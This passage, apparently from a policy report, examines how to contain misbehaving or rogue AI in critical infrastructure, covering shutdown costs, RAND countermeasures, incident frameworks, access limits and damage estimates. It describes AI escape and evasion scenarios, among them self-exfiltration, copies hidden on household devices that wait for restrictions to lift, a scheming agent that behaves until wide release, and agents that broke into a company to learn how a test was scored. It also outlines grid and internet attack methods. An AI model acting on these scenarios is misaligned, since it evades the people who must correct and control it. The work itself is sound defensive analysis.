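The trading pauses that the SEC had introduced after the Flash Crash did little to stop Knight's losses. Arab News' *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market* reports that they affected only five stocks, and cites an unnamed source who said the exchange had no problems with its circuit breakers. So few stocks were paused partly because the 2010 rules did not apply until 9:45, when Knight's servers had been trading for 15 minutes, and partly because the pauses reacted only to sudden moves. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, but most of those moves were presumably too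 early or too gradual to trigger a pause.

Even a perfectly timed pause would have helped Knight less than the pause in the 2010 Flash Crash helped the market. Prices in 2010 could recover once buyers had a few seconds to return, but Knight had already bought and sold shares by mistake. Pausing one stock would not have undone those trades or stopped the servers from trading the other 153. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30%, Daily Maverick reported. Schapiro argued that the pauses and the rules on cancelling trades had helped to limit the incident, according to a summary titled *Chairman Schapiro Statement on Knight Capital Group Trading Issue*. That is plausible for other investors, but Knight still had to bear most of its loss.

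An internal limit at Knight could have stopped the servers much sooner, for example by comparing the orders they sent with the orders they received. Knight already had an automatic stop for some of one trading group's strategies, but not for these servers.

An AI agent that deletes data is more like Knight's servers than like the Flash Crash. Each command looks valid on its own, there may be no price or other public signal that something is wrong, and a pause does not bring the data back. The internet also has no central body that can pause all activity, as the exchange paused trading for five seconds during the Flash Crash. Diagnosis could be harder than it was at Knight, because an AI agent might react to technicians' attempts to fix it, which Knight's old program did not.

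### What it costs to switch systems off

Disconnecting from the market would have cost Knight part of a morning's business, but switching off a cloud provider or a national network would cost far more because so many other people rely on it. Vermeer's RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (November 2025) lists industrial control systems, finance, public safety, traffic control and the military among the functions that depend on the internet. Vermeer expects an unprepared shutdown to cause massive economic harm but gives no figure.

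Accidental outages give some idea of what switching systems off would cost. The 15-hour AWS outage of October 2025 cost US companies roughly $40 million an hour. A national shutdown would be much more expensive. A hypothetical country that produces $10 billion of goods and services a day would lose $1 billion a day if a shutdown stopped a tenth of that output, though the daily loss would probably not stay constant. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that losing digital infrastructure for days could severely disrupt supply chains. Shops can sell their existing stock for a while, but they need working systems to order more.

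Switching systems off would also hinder the response itself, because people use the same networks to call for help, pay for supplies and send out repairs. In 1988, many sites that disconnected to escape the Morris worm also missed the instructions for removing it. In 2003, the Slammer worm disrupted cash machines and emergency dispatch. Responders now also use AI, as Hugging Face did in July 2026, and a shutdown could cut them off from any model they do not run themselves.

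Officials would also have to decide before they knew how serious the threat was. A shutdown is worthwhile on average if

chance that the threat is real × harm the shutdown would prevent > cost of the shutdown

Suppose shutting down part of a cloud provider costs $600 million, about as much as the October outage, and there is a 10% chance that the threat is real. To justify its cost, the shutdown would have to prevent at least $6 billion in harm if the threat is real. A shutdown like this would have been worthwhile against NotPetya, which cost about $10 billion, if it had stopped most of the spread. But nine times out of ten the shutdown would be unnecessary, and the provider's managers would have to explain the false alarm to angry customers. They might well wait for more evidence while the number of affected systems grew.

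People sometimes delay for reasons other than the losses a shutdown would cause. OpenAI could have stopped its cybersecurity test after the alert on June 27, 2026, and lost only some research time, but its staff did not think stopping was necessary.

### Three ways to fight an AI that has spread around the world

Vermeer considers an extreme case in which a rogue AI has spread around the world or is about to, can survive without people to maintain its machines, and poses an imminent threat to humanity or the US government. He looks for countermeasures that the United States could take quickly and alone, and that would take effect worldwide. This excludes local measures such as dividing networks or cutting power to a data centre, though he thinks these are probably essential to any overall strategy.

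#### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires and could damage the electronics an AI runs on. The field can reach about 50,000 volts per metre, which would produce 500 volts in a one-centimetre wire and possibly destroy small components connected to it. But many data centres could survive because buildings weaken the pulse. Metal siding without windows reduces the field to a tenth, and concrete also helps. The power grid is more exposed because its long cables pick up more energy.

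A bigger warhead makes little difference, because the field stops getting stronger above a certain explosive power. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce more than three-quarters of the maximum field over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one, and it is not known how long that takes.

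This plan makes sense only if four assumptions hold. The pulse would have to do enough damage, which nobody can confirm without setting one off. The United States would need enough suitable warheads and missiles. The damage would have to hinder the AI more than the people fighting it. And other nuclear powers would have to not retaliate, even though the explosions would look exactly like a first strike. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four hold. If people knew where the AI was running, cutting the power there would do less harm than a pulse.

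#### Shutting down the internet

The purpose of shutting down the internet would be to stop the AI from spreading further and its copies from coordinating. One way is to attack the border gateway protocol, which networks use to share which addresses they can reach. If all the largest network operators withdrew their routes at once, nearly the entire internet would become unreachable. However, most of these operators are probably outside the United States, and automatic monitoring would probably reverse or filter out the sudden change.

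The domain name system, which translates website names into numeric addresses, is an easier target. It relies on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many computers keep copies of the information, so most lookups would keep working for about a day after a shutdown. A worm spreading at WannaCry's estimated rate could double 20 times in that time, which would be disastrous. The delay would matter much less with an AI program that takes three days to double, because the number of copies would grow by only about a quarter.

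The domain name system is mainly a convenience for people. If it were shut down, an AI that had saved the numeric addresses could continue to use the internet, while most people could not find their bank's website. The shutdown could therefore do more harm to the people responding than to the AI.

Cutting physical connections would be harder to get around, but networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and over 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Vermeer expects that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important groups of cables would disrupt a large majority of traffic. Satellites and private cables would still provide some routes, and sending a short instruction takes much less capacity than transferring a whole model. The shutdown could therefore considerably slow the copying of an AI without preventing existing copies from coordinating.

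None of these methods would remove the AI from the machines it already occupied. People would have to do that separately without the internet.

#### AI tools

The remaining option is to release specialised AI programs against the rogue AI. Vermeer discusses two kinds. "Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI and delete it.

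Both would have to break into computers and stay there. That looks more realistic than it did when Vermeer wrote, because GPT-6.2 Astra has since broken into the AI Security Institute's hardened test network. Digital vermin would also have to adapt faster than the rogue AI could remove them. A built-in kill switch would make cleanup easier, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

A hunter/killer AI would have to stay under human control, and Vermeer suspects that the necessary restrictions could make it too weak to defeat a rogue AI. But its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to rely on stolen computing power on scattered devices.

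Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI could have serious side effects. The vermin would slow down a hospital's computers along with any AI hidden on them, much as the Morris worm slowed down research computers. A hunter/killer AI that escaped control would be a second rogue AI, with better hardware than the first. Both would also need the internet to reach infected machines, so shutting it down could hinder them. Vermeer suggests using them before a shutdown, but that gives the rogue AI longer to spread.

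He considers AI tools more likely to work than the other two options, though still highly speculative. He concludes that existing tools may not be effective against an AI that has spread worldwide, so preventing that spread and planning with other countries beforehand are especially important. His pessimism is convincing for that case, but it applies much less to an AI that still runs in a few known places.

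### A framework for choosing a response

Gruetzemacher covers a wider range of incidents, including some that a single company can end. He distinguishes accidental loss of control, which arises from how systems interact or how much people depend on them, from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI intentionally undermines human control. For accidents he recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset, like trading halts. Against an adversary he recommends deliberate escalation, with each measure staying in place until people have verified that the threat is over. Both scales have three classes of severity:

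| Class | Accidental: circuit breakers | Adversarial: escalation |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no significant limits on infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against it |
| 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks | Cutting networks, denying the AI computing power, international action |
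| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

Gruetzemacher proposes that people use a class of measures only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the measures would cause. He generally advises against automatic circuit breakers for the highest class because a false alarm could be catastrophic.

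His framework also includes a step between containment and restoration, in which people neutralise the threat. Otherwise the AI may start again when they reconnect everything. In one of his examples, an AI hides pieces of itself on household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news for signs that the restrictions are ending. The example is speculative, but it shows how an adversary could make a shutdown last much longer than an accident would. At $1 billion a day, a month spent searching for hidden copies would cost $30 billion. Replacing all the networks and computers would be the surest remedy, but it would cost even more.

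The framework works best when responders can tell an accident from an adversary, but Gruetzemacher mostly does not address detection and verification. Telling the two apart can be difficult. In the July 2026 attack, the agents broke into another company's systems, which looks adversarial, but their main aim was to find out how a test was scored. If responders mistook an adversary for an accident, they might reset the circuit breaker and let the attack continue. Responders who made the opposite mistake could keep essential services offline for weeks while they searched for a nonexistent adversary.

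Circuit breakers also have to suit the systems they protect. Gruetzemacher wants them to disconnect systems by default if the breaker itself stops working. That is sensible for an AI agent with access to a database, but disconnection is not always safe. In the 2025 blackout, for example, cutting off Spanish customers tended to raise voltage that was already too high. Some of the accidents in his framework also develop over years, as people lose the skills to manage without AI, so there is no sudden change for a circuit breaker to react to.

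### Whether people could starve a misbehaving AI

AI systems need infrastructure at least as much as people do. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, power, factories and robots as things an advanced AI would need to operate worldwide. People still build the chips, run the power stations and replace broken parts. So if people can cut off the machines an AI runs on, they may not need to attack it across the whole internet.

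Switching off the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 would have been fairly easy, because they all ran on OpenAI's computers. The same applies to any AI that depends on a large model and specialised chips. A data centre that draws a gigawatt is hard to hide, and its owner or the local authorities can usually shut it down.

People can use that advantage only if they know where the AI is running and it is running in few enough places to shut down. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which a capable AI has escaped control but still depends on identifiable computers and has not set up reserves elsewhere. After that, the problem may grow abruptly. He expects an incident that spreads beyond one data centre to involve many more than two or three. If Zhou and Freeman are right that small models will soon be able to copy themselves between household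 devices, some AI systems may not need a data centre. Disconnecting a single building would not stop such systems, though they would be less capable than the largest models.

Authorities also have to be able to reach the machines. A government cannot order a shutdown in another country, so it would need that country's help or would have to violate its sovereignty. Even at home, cutting off grid power to stop an AI might not be enough, because the data centres in Virginia that switched to backup power in 2024 would presumably do so again. Somebody might also have to enter the building and turn off the generators.

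Withholding maintenance and new chips takes much longer to work, because existing machines can keep running for some time. It could limit an AI that planned to grow over several years, but it would not stop an attack that lasts an afternoon. It also would not work against the AI in Vermeer's scenario, which he assumes can survive without human maintainers. As of 2026, no AI has shown that it can run the whole chain from power station to chip factory, so this assumption describes a possible future.

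Dependence could also protect the AI. If a misbehaving agent runs in the same data centre that a hospital and a bank use, shutting the data centre down to stop the agent would also disrupt the hospital and the bank. People might hesitate to do it even if they knew where the agent was, especially if the hospital and the bank no longer had a way to work without the data centre. Separate facilities for essential services would make the decision easier.

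Cutting off power works much better when it is selective. A regional blackout might stop every copy of an AI there, but it would also stop water pumps, and hospitals would eventually run out of generator fuel. A stored copy of the AI needs no power, and could start running again when the electricity came back.

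## What keeps a failure from spreading

Operators have less need to shut down a power grid or a cloud provider if ordinary barriers already keep failures small. Some barriers limit how many systems a failure can reach, and others reduce the loss at each system or the time people need to restore it. They all cost money or make systems less convenient to use, even in years when nothing goes wrong.

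### Separate networks

Dividing a network limits how many computers a faulty AI agent can reach. If a company splits a network of 1,000 computers into ten networks of 100, an agent that might have reached all 1,000 can reach only 100 unless it finds a way into the others. Utilities mainly use this method to separate their control systems from the business network, where staff read email. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, recommends a buffer zone for data that has to pass between the two.

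Operators can also divide the control system itself. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (SANS and E-ISAC, 2016) describes software that limits one workstation to the breakers (large power switches) in the east of a region and another to those in the west. An intruder at one workstation can then switch off only half the region, unless it bypasses the software and sends commands straight to the equipment.

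Keeping networks separate is inconvenient, so companies make exceptions. Managers want live data from the control system, and suppliers want to maintain their equipment remotely. Each exception is a possible route for an AI agent, as OpenAI's package service was in July 2026. Even a network with no outside connection isn't completely safe. The Stuxnet worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, probably reached Iran's isolated nuclear equipment on USB drives.

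In May 2026, CISA began asking operators of critical infrastructure to prepare to disconnect from suppliers and from their own business networks during a conflict, under a programme called CI Fortify. According to the American Hospital Association (2026), this could let essential services continue instead of shutting down completely. The agency wants operators to be able to run in isolation "for weeks to months", Cybersecurity Dive reports. CISA is concerned with hostile states, but the same preparation would help against a misbehaving AI elsewhere on the internet, though not against one already inside the isolated systems. A utility that relied on an AI model in the cloud would also lose access to it when it disconnected.

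### Narrow and short-lived access

A credential that covers only one task limits what a misbehaving AI system can reach, even on an open network. If the token at PocketOS had allowed changes only to web domains, it could not have been used to delete the database.

Expiry dates limit how long a stolen credential is useful. A company that creates one key a day has 365 working keys for an intruder to find if each lasts a year, but only one if each lasts a day. The agents that attacked Hugging Face started with credentials from a public dataset, and those credentials would have been useless if they had expired.

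The RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) recommends narrow, time-limited access for agents and rate limits, which cap how many actions an agent can take in an hour. Jackson suggests applying rate limits to other companies' agents too, in case one mistakenly orders a part thousands of times. In the earlier example, an agent deleted 500 databases an hour for six hours, causing a $21 million loss. A limit of ten deletions an hour would have reduced the loss to $420,000 over the same six hours.

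These restrictions interrupt legitimate work when a credential expires or a busy agent reaches its rate limit. Everyone also depends on the service that issues new credentials, so its failure could lock them all out. A rate limit doesn't help when a single command causes all the damage, as at PocketOS, and short-lived credentials don't stop an agent that has permission to renew them.

### Staged updates

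Suppliers can limit the reach of a faulty update by sending it to a few customers first. In July 2024, a CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million computers. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of them and waited two hours before sending it to the rest, only about 85,000 would have crashed. Suppliers can release new versions of AI models in the same way.

Releasing an update in stages delays it for some customers. When the update fixes a flaw that attackers are already using, the customers who receive it last stay exposed longest. Staging also misses faults that take a long time to appear or appear only under heavy load. OpenAI tried its flattering version of GPT-4o on a small group of users and saw good results, and the defect in Microsoft's email gateways caused trouble only under heavy load. An agent could likewise work well for weeks before it met a situation it handled badly, and a scheming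 agent could behave well until its developer had released it widely.

### Varied software

Geer, Schneier and their co-authors wanted to limit how far a failure could spread by making computers less alike. In *CyberInsecurity*, their 2003 warning about Microsoft's dominance, they argued that by tying its applications closely to Windows, the company made its software more complex, and so more prone to flaws, and made it harder for customers to leave. They suggested that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or a government.

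Such a rule would halve the number of machines a worm could infect. Like patching, it would also slow a worm that picks targets at random. WannaCry's estimated doubling time would rise from 1.2 hours to 2.4, so after a day of unchecked growth, one infected machine would become about 1,000 instead of about a million.

Scott Charney, then Microsoft's chief security strategist, replied in 2004 that a second operating system would hardly deter a skilled attacker. He said real diversity would take thousands of systems, which would be nearly impossible to connect. He was right about determined attackers, who can prepare a method for each system. But many worms have relied on flaws in one company's software, and even a second system would have helped against those.

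Competing products also often share components. In 2021, a flaw in Log4j, a free program that records what software does, affected products from many rival companies. Running two systems also takes more staff time, because staff have to learn, test and patch both, and they may do each less thoroughly. Variety helps only if one system can do the other's work. A hospital that needs both systems to admit a patient, each with a 1% chance of failing, has roughly a 2% chance of being unable to admit anyone.

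AI makes variety in software somewhat less protective. Guan and colleagues built an experimental worm that developed separate attacks for Linux and Windows machines, so a mix of the two hindered it less than it would hinder an ordinary worm. Using AI models from several suppliers also gives less protection than one might expect from their number, because different models often make the same mistakes.

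### Offline backups

Backups speed up recovery if the failure can't reach them too. PocketOS kept its recent backups with the same provider as its live data, and Maersk's surviving copy of its login records was offline only by luck. SANS and E-ISAC recommend that utilities keep copies of their control system files and installers, and record a digital fingerprint of each installer so that staff can tell whether anyone has altered it.

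An offline copy is always somewhat out of date, so staff who restore from it lose or have to redo any work done since it was made. Offline copies also give little protection against slow damage. If an agent altered a company's records for three months before anyone noticed, and the company kept daily backups for only 30 days, every backup would contain false records.

### The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid

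When these barriers fail, people may still be able to run the equipment by hand. On December 23, 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three regional power companies in Ukraine. The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) calls it the first publicly acknowledged power outage caused by a cyberattack.

The attackers emailed employees Word and Excel files that installed the BlackEnergy 3 malware when someone opened them and enabled macros. They then stole credentials from the business networks and used them to log in to the control networks, which apparently didn't require a second proof of identity. They may have been inside for six months or more before the attack. That afternoon, they attacked all three companies within half an hour and opened breakers through the operators' own control software. SANS and E-ISAC saw no sign that the attackers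 had exploited a software flaw at any stage. An AI agent with an operator's credentials could also open breakers through that software.

The attackers also tried to delay repairs. They wiped computers and permanently disabled the devices that carried commands to the substations, the local sites that house the breakers. They scheduled backup power supplies to shut down and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls so that customers couldn't report the outage.

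Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. All customers had power again within three to six hours, according to SANS. The companies were still running their networks with restrictions two months later.

The companies could recover quickly because they had kept older controls alongside the automated ones. The substations still had manual controls from the Soviet era, E&E News reported. US Senator Jim Risch said that Ukraine had partly thwarted the attack only because "they were not as sophisticated as the rest of the world" (Office of Senator Risch, 2017). But the companies had automated enough for someone to open breakers remotely, which gave the attackers their route and, SANS and E-ISAC think, made the companies attractive targets.

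A six-hour outage for 225,000 customers amounts to 1.35 million customer-hours without electricity. If crews had needed ten days to replace the ruined devices before restoring power, the total would have been 54 million, 40 times as much. SANS warns that utilities that rely more on automation may be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand.

SANS points out that local power grids often keep running when a utility loses its control computers, because breakers stay open or closed until something changes them. An AI that crashed those computers would therefore usually do less immediate harm than one that sent valid commands through them. The crash would matter more if something else had already caused an outage.

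The attack persuaded Risch and others to propose a bill on deliberately simple technology. The bill would set up a two-year programme at US national laboratories to test devices, including analogue ones, that could isolate the grid's most important control systems (Office of Senator Risch, 2019). Congress passed a version in December 2019 as part of a defence law.

### Whether AI removes the manual fallback

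*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* argues most directly for analogue backups. The paper recommends that water and energy systems have local controls that people can operate when they no longer trust the network, and that governments and operators keep non-digital copies of critical records and manual ways to send signals. An AI that has spread through the network can't change these backups remotely. The paper says they are scarce because of their cost and overconfidence in digital defences.

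Analogue backups can still fail if an attacker knows about them. In one of the paper's scenarios, a state directs an AI system to disrupt another country's election. The system learns from stolen documents that the electoral commission prints its voter lists a week before the vote, so it wipes the servers and their backups the day before printing. The scenario describes misuse, but a misbehaving AI with the same access could time an attack the same way.

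Manual controls are also useless without people who can operate them. Kyivoblenergo, one of the Ukrainian companies, lost 30 substations. If a crew needs an hour for each substation, including travel, ten crews can restore all 30 in three hours, while two crews need 15 hours. A utility that let AI run its network and dismissed most of its field staff might recover much more slowly, even if it kept every manual switch.

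People who keep their jobs may also lose their skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland before and after their clinics began to use AI to spot growths in the bowel. The share of examinations without AI in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28% to 22%. The study compared two periods, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. The result may not apply to simple tasks such as closing a breaker, but it suggests that judgement can decline within months.

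Operators can automate equipment and still keep a fallback. CISA advises them to practise running equipment manually and to test their backup arrangements routinely. Suppose that keeping eight extra crews for manual operation costs a utility $2 million a year, and that once in 50 years the crews prevent $200 million in losses from a long power cut. They save an average of $4 million a year, which is more than they cost. But most of the saving goes to customers while the utility pays the wages, so it may cut the crews unless a regulator requires them or lets it recover the cost.

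Pendleton and colleagues want federal and state governments, businesses and other organisations to address such problems now by applying established methods for adopting risky technology to AI in critical infrastructure. They argue that this is affordable while companies are spending heavily on AI, and that fixing problems could become prohibitively expensive once AI is built into essential services. That is plausible for staffing, since a utility can keep an experienced crew more easily than it can rebuild one ten years later, but less clearly so for software permissions, which a company can often tighten at any time.

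### AI as a defender

AI can also help contain failures, mainly by helping people detect them sooner. The attackers in Ukraine had months in which someone might have noticed them. Suppose a utility's monitoring system checks a million events a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand. Staff face 1,000 false alarms and will probably miss a real one. If an AI model can correctly dismiss 990 of them, people can investigate the other ten. Hugging Face credits an AI system of this kind with detecting the agents in July 2026.

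Detection could improve a lot. The paper on military cyber agents lists four cases, including breaches at the insurer Anthem and the phone company AT&T, in which hundreds of gigabytes left a network before anyone raised the alarm. It proposes AI systems that learn the normal activity of a power or water plant and report departures from it, as well as decoy computers that lure a hostile AI to where people can study it. The paper doesn't test either proposal.

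AI has shortened part of the patching process too. In August 2025, in the final of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 54 of 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average. Models have since become much better at finding flaws, but somebody still has to install the patch. If a supplier takes ten days to write a patch and a power company takes 60 days to test and install it, the flaw stays open for 70 days. Using AI to write the patch in one day only reduces this to 61. Control systems are particularly slow to patch because a restart can interrupt the service, and rushing a patch can also cause outages.

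Attackers benefit from the same abilities, often without waiting for a maintenance window. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026 by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, says attackers already use AI to target industrial controllers too fast for traditional defences to keep up. It makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration, including some on using AI to defend control systems, based on discussions with nearly 70 people from industry and government. The advice may be right, but companies that sell such defences stand to gain from it.

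A defensive AI can also become a hazard. To isolate infected machines within seconds, it needs permission to disconnect them, and it could disconnect healthy ones by mistake. If it runs on the same model as the agent it monitors, it may also miss the same problems that agent misses. An operator can reduce the risk from mistaken disconnections by letting the AI isolate a few office computers on its own but requiring a person to approve anything that affects the power supply. Waiting for approval does little harm when the number of infected machines takes days to double, but a program as fast as Slammer could spread widely in that time.

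### How far resilience can go

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put barriers like these at the centre of AI policy. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and especially slowly where errors are dangerous. That would give people time to add monitoring, fail-safes and limits on access. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, meaning the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, over attempts to keep powerful models in the hands of a few companies. They warn that such attempts would create single points of failure.

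Jackson reaches a similar conclusion from a more pessimistic starting point. He builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little time to correct errors. AI agents add complexity and speed, so Jackson thinks people should assume AI accidents will keep happening. He compares these accidents to forest fires, and barriers to the firebreaks that stop them from spreading.

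Jackson also argues that resilience is a competitive advantage. Suppose a country gains 100 units a year from AI and loses 95 to accidents, for a net gain of 5. A country that starts later but has 5% lower accident losses nets 9.75 a year. If it starts two years late, it overtakes the leader about four years after the leader began. This result depends heavily on accident losses being very large. If the leader lost only 10 units a year, the same 5% reduction would take more than 350 years to make up for the late start.

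A company's resilience also depends on its suppliers, and it may decide not to pay for barriers because a failure could still reach it through a careless one. Jackson notes that researchers saw the same problem in infrastructure protection after September 11, 2001, when the suggested answer was for businesses to act together. He thinks infrastructure operators are especially well placed to help because so many failures would pass through their networks. For example, a data centre that could identify and stop one customer's misbehaving AI would not have to switch off everyone else's systems.

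The main objection is that barriers that work against today's accidents may not work against a far more capable AI. Suppose an attacker must get past three independent barriers, each of which stops 90% of attempts. One attempt in a thousand succeeds, so 700 independent attempts have about a 50% chance of at least one success. If a more capable AI can get past each barrier half the time, one attempt in eight succeeds, and ten independent attempts have about a 74% chance of at least one success. Adding barriers helps, but an AI that finds a weakness they all share can get past all of them.

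Some researchers at RAND are more optimistic. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* suggests that isolation, encryption and limits on data transfer could protect infrastructure even from an AI much more intelligent than people. It also suggests requiring several people to approve a dangerous action, because an AI might fail to persuade all of them. If an AI has a 20% chance of persuading each of three people, and they judge independently, it has a 0.8% chance of persuading all three. If all three rely on the same forged report, the chance could be close to 20%.

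Critics reply that human attackers have already got past several of these safeguards, and that the world has too much vulnerable equipment to protect in time. A superintelligent AI might also cause harm in ways nobody has prepared for. The criticism about time seems stronger than the claim that protection is impossible. Good encryption doesn't fail just because an attacker is clever, but companies have neglected much simpler measures for decades. The optimistic argument is therefore more convincing for a small number of well-protected control systems than for society as a whole.

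More realistic tests could help settle the disagreement. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the AI Security Institute's hardened network on every attempt, which supports the critics, but no security team was trying to stop it. The case for resilience would be stronger if models kept failing against a similar network with alert defenders and correctly limited credentials, and much weaker if they kept succeeding as defenders improved.

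Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on AI entering dangerous work slowly, but Pendleton and colleagues write that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core operations of critical infrastructure. Knowing how many utilities let AI change equipment settings without approval, and how many could still run for a week without AI, would show who is closer to the truth. Accident records would help too, if they included near misses. If losses stayed flat while agents became more capable and more common, that would suggest that barriers were keeping up, though an AI might also cause no harm for a long time because it was waiting for a better opportunity.

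## How the possible harm has been estimated

Barriers cost money every year, so the number worth building depends on how much harm they would prevent. Researchers have tried to estimate that harm by using loss models to calculate the cost of imagined events, surveying experts about how likely such events are, and running exercises to see what officials and analysts would do in a simulated crisis. The results range from about a billion dollars a year to $16 trillion for one attack, partly because the studies address different questions. Most of the studies concern deliberate attacks by people.

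### Lloyd's blackout scenario

In 2015, the insurance market Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies published *Business Blackout*, which estimated the cost of a cyberattack on the US power grid and how much of it insurers would have to pay. In the scenario, hackers use malware to damage 50 generators. The resulting blackout covers 15 states and Washington, DC, and leaves 93 million people without power, according to Insurance Journal. In the most severe version, losses reach $1 trillion and insurance claims exceed $70 billion.

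Most of the blackout's reach comes from cascading failures. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, points out that the attackers needed to take down only 10% of the generators they targeted to cause a widespread blackout.

In the middle version of the scenario, half the power is back within three days and 90% within three weeks. Households and businesses lose about $130 billion directly. Indirect effects on the economy over the next five years raise the total to $544 billion, so about three-quarters of the loss depends on assumptions about how the economy would recover.

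The scenario's main weakness is its assumption that hackers could carry out the attack. In a US government test in 2007, engineers wrecked a generator by repeatedly disconnecting it and reconnecting it out of step with the grid, but they had switched off its protective equipment first. Real attackers would have to get past that equipment at dozens of sites without anyone noticing. The scenario is therefore more useful as an estimate of what a long blackout would cost than as evidence that hackers could cause one.

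### Lloyd's payment system scenario

In 2023, Lloyd's and the Cambridge centre estimated how much economic output 107 countries would lose over five years if a cyberattack hit a major payment system. The attack was one of nine hypothetical disasters in the same project, and they estimated its effects at three levels of severity. Lloyd's gives the weighted average loss as $3.5 trillion, or roughly 0.7% of what the world would produce in that time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Economy Could Lose $3.5trn in Systemic Cyber-Attack* gives the range as $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion.

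The average of $3.5 trillion is close to the bottom of this range because the milder cases have much larger weights. The $16 trillion case can have a weight of at most about 9%, which would require the middle case to have none.

These numbers are very hard to check. The Record's *Lloyd’s of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* quotes the company describing the attacks as ones "which have never been seen". NotPetya, probably the costliest cyberattack so far, caused losses of about $10 billion, so the losses in even the mildest case are 220 times as large. Lloyd's also sells cyber insurance and benefits when customers take such losses seriously. But a payment system is the kind of shared dependency that makes very large losses possible, and the lack of a precedent doesn't show that the estimate is too high.

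### How loss models treat dependence

How a model treats dependence can change its result as much as how many computers are affected. Lloyd's 2019 worm scenarios, reviewed in Halstead and Righetti's study of worms, use a multiplier for each industry to estimate losses at other firms. These indirect losses make up about 31% of the total, compared with about 80% in the NotPetya estimate by Crosignani's team.

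In the mildest of the 2019 scenarios, direct losses are $59 billion and total losses are $85 billion. If the ratio of indirect to direct losses were the same as NotPetya's, the total would be about $300 billion. That is probably too high for a typical worm, because the NotPetya figures come from only eight infected companies, including Maersk, on which unusually many other firms relied. But Lloyd's explains little about how it calculated its multipliers, so it is hard to tell which ratio is more accurate.

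### Why a $10 billion threshold may be more useful than $100 billion

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* works backward from a loss of $100 billion to the kind of AI-enabled attack that would cause it. An attack would cause a loss of that size if it left around 100 million people without power for roughly a week.

That comes to $1,000 per person. Lloyd's estimates similar direct losses in the middle version of its blackout scenario, about $1,400 per person for a somewhat longer outage. Including five years of indirect effects raises its estimate to about $5,800. The two studies therefore seem to differ mainly in how much of the later economic damage they count.

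GovAI estimates that the $100 billion attack would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any recorded cyberattack on a grid. The 2015 attack in Ukraine caused up to 1.35 million customer-hours without power. A week without power for 100 million people is 16.8 billion person-hours, or about 12,000 times as much, though the comparison is inexact because one customer can be a whole household.

The study covers two ways to cause such a blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or they could start a cascade and then keep operators from restoring power. Either way, they would need many different skills and would have to coordinate work at dozens to hundreds of targets. A worm's author, by contrast, mainly needs an elite exploit, and the worm then spreads by itself. GovAI considers the capacity to organise a large operation the main constraint on attacking the grid.

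The size of the hypothetical loss matters because developers and governments use damage thresholds to decide which AI capabilities require costly safeguards. The thresholds differ. Halstead and Righetti note that California's SB 53 law uses $1 billion, while OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion in damage.

GovAI argues that a $100 billion grid attack is a poor trigger for safeguards designed specifically against it. An AI system that let unskilled people carry out such an attack would probably pose more serious dangers in other fields, which would call for safeguards anyway. The most capable states may already be able to do it, but outside a war the risk of retaliation gives them strong reasons not to, so it is unclear how much AI assistance would add to the risk from them. A $10 billion attack appears qualitatively easier, so a threshold at that level could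 be more useful for deciding when to act.

The lower threshold also suits misbehaving AI better. At the same cost per person, a $10 billion loss requires a week without power for 10 million people, or about 17 hours for 100 million. Accidents have caused losses close to this size. The blackout of August 2003 cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada and cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. A software fault that disabled the alarms at an Ohio utility contributed to the blackout, and no attacker was involved.

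The constraint GovAI identifies may also be weaker for AI agents than for people. Fear of retaliation wouldn't restrain an AI system as it restrains a government, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 worked together although nobody had organised them. But they attacked one company over the internet, which is far simpler than keeping hundreds of substations with different equipment out of service for a week.

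### What experts and forecasters expect from worms

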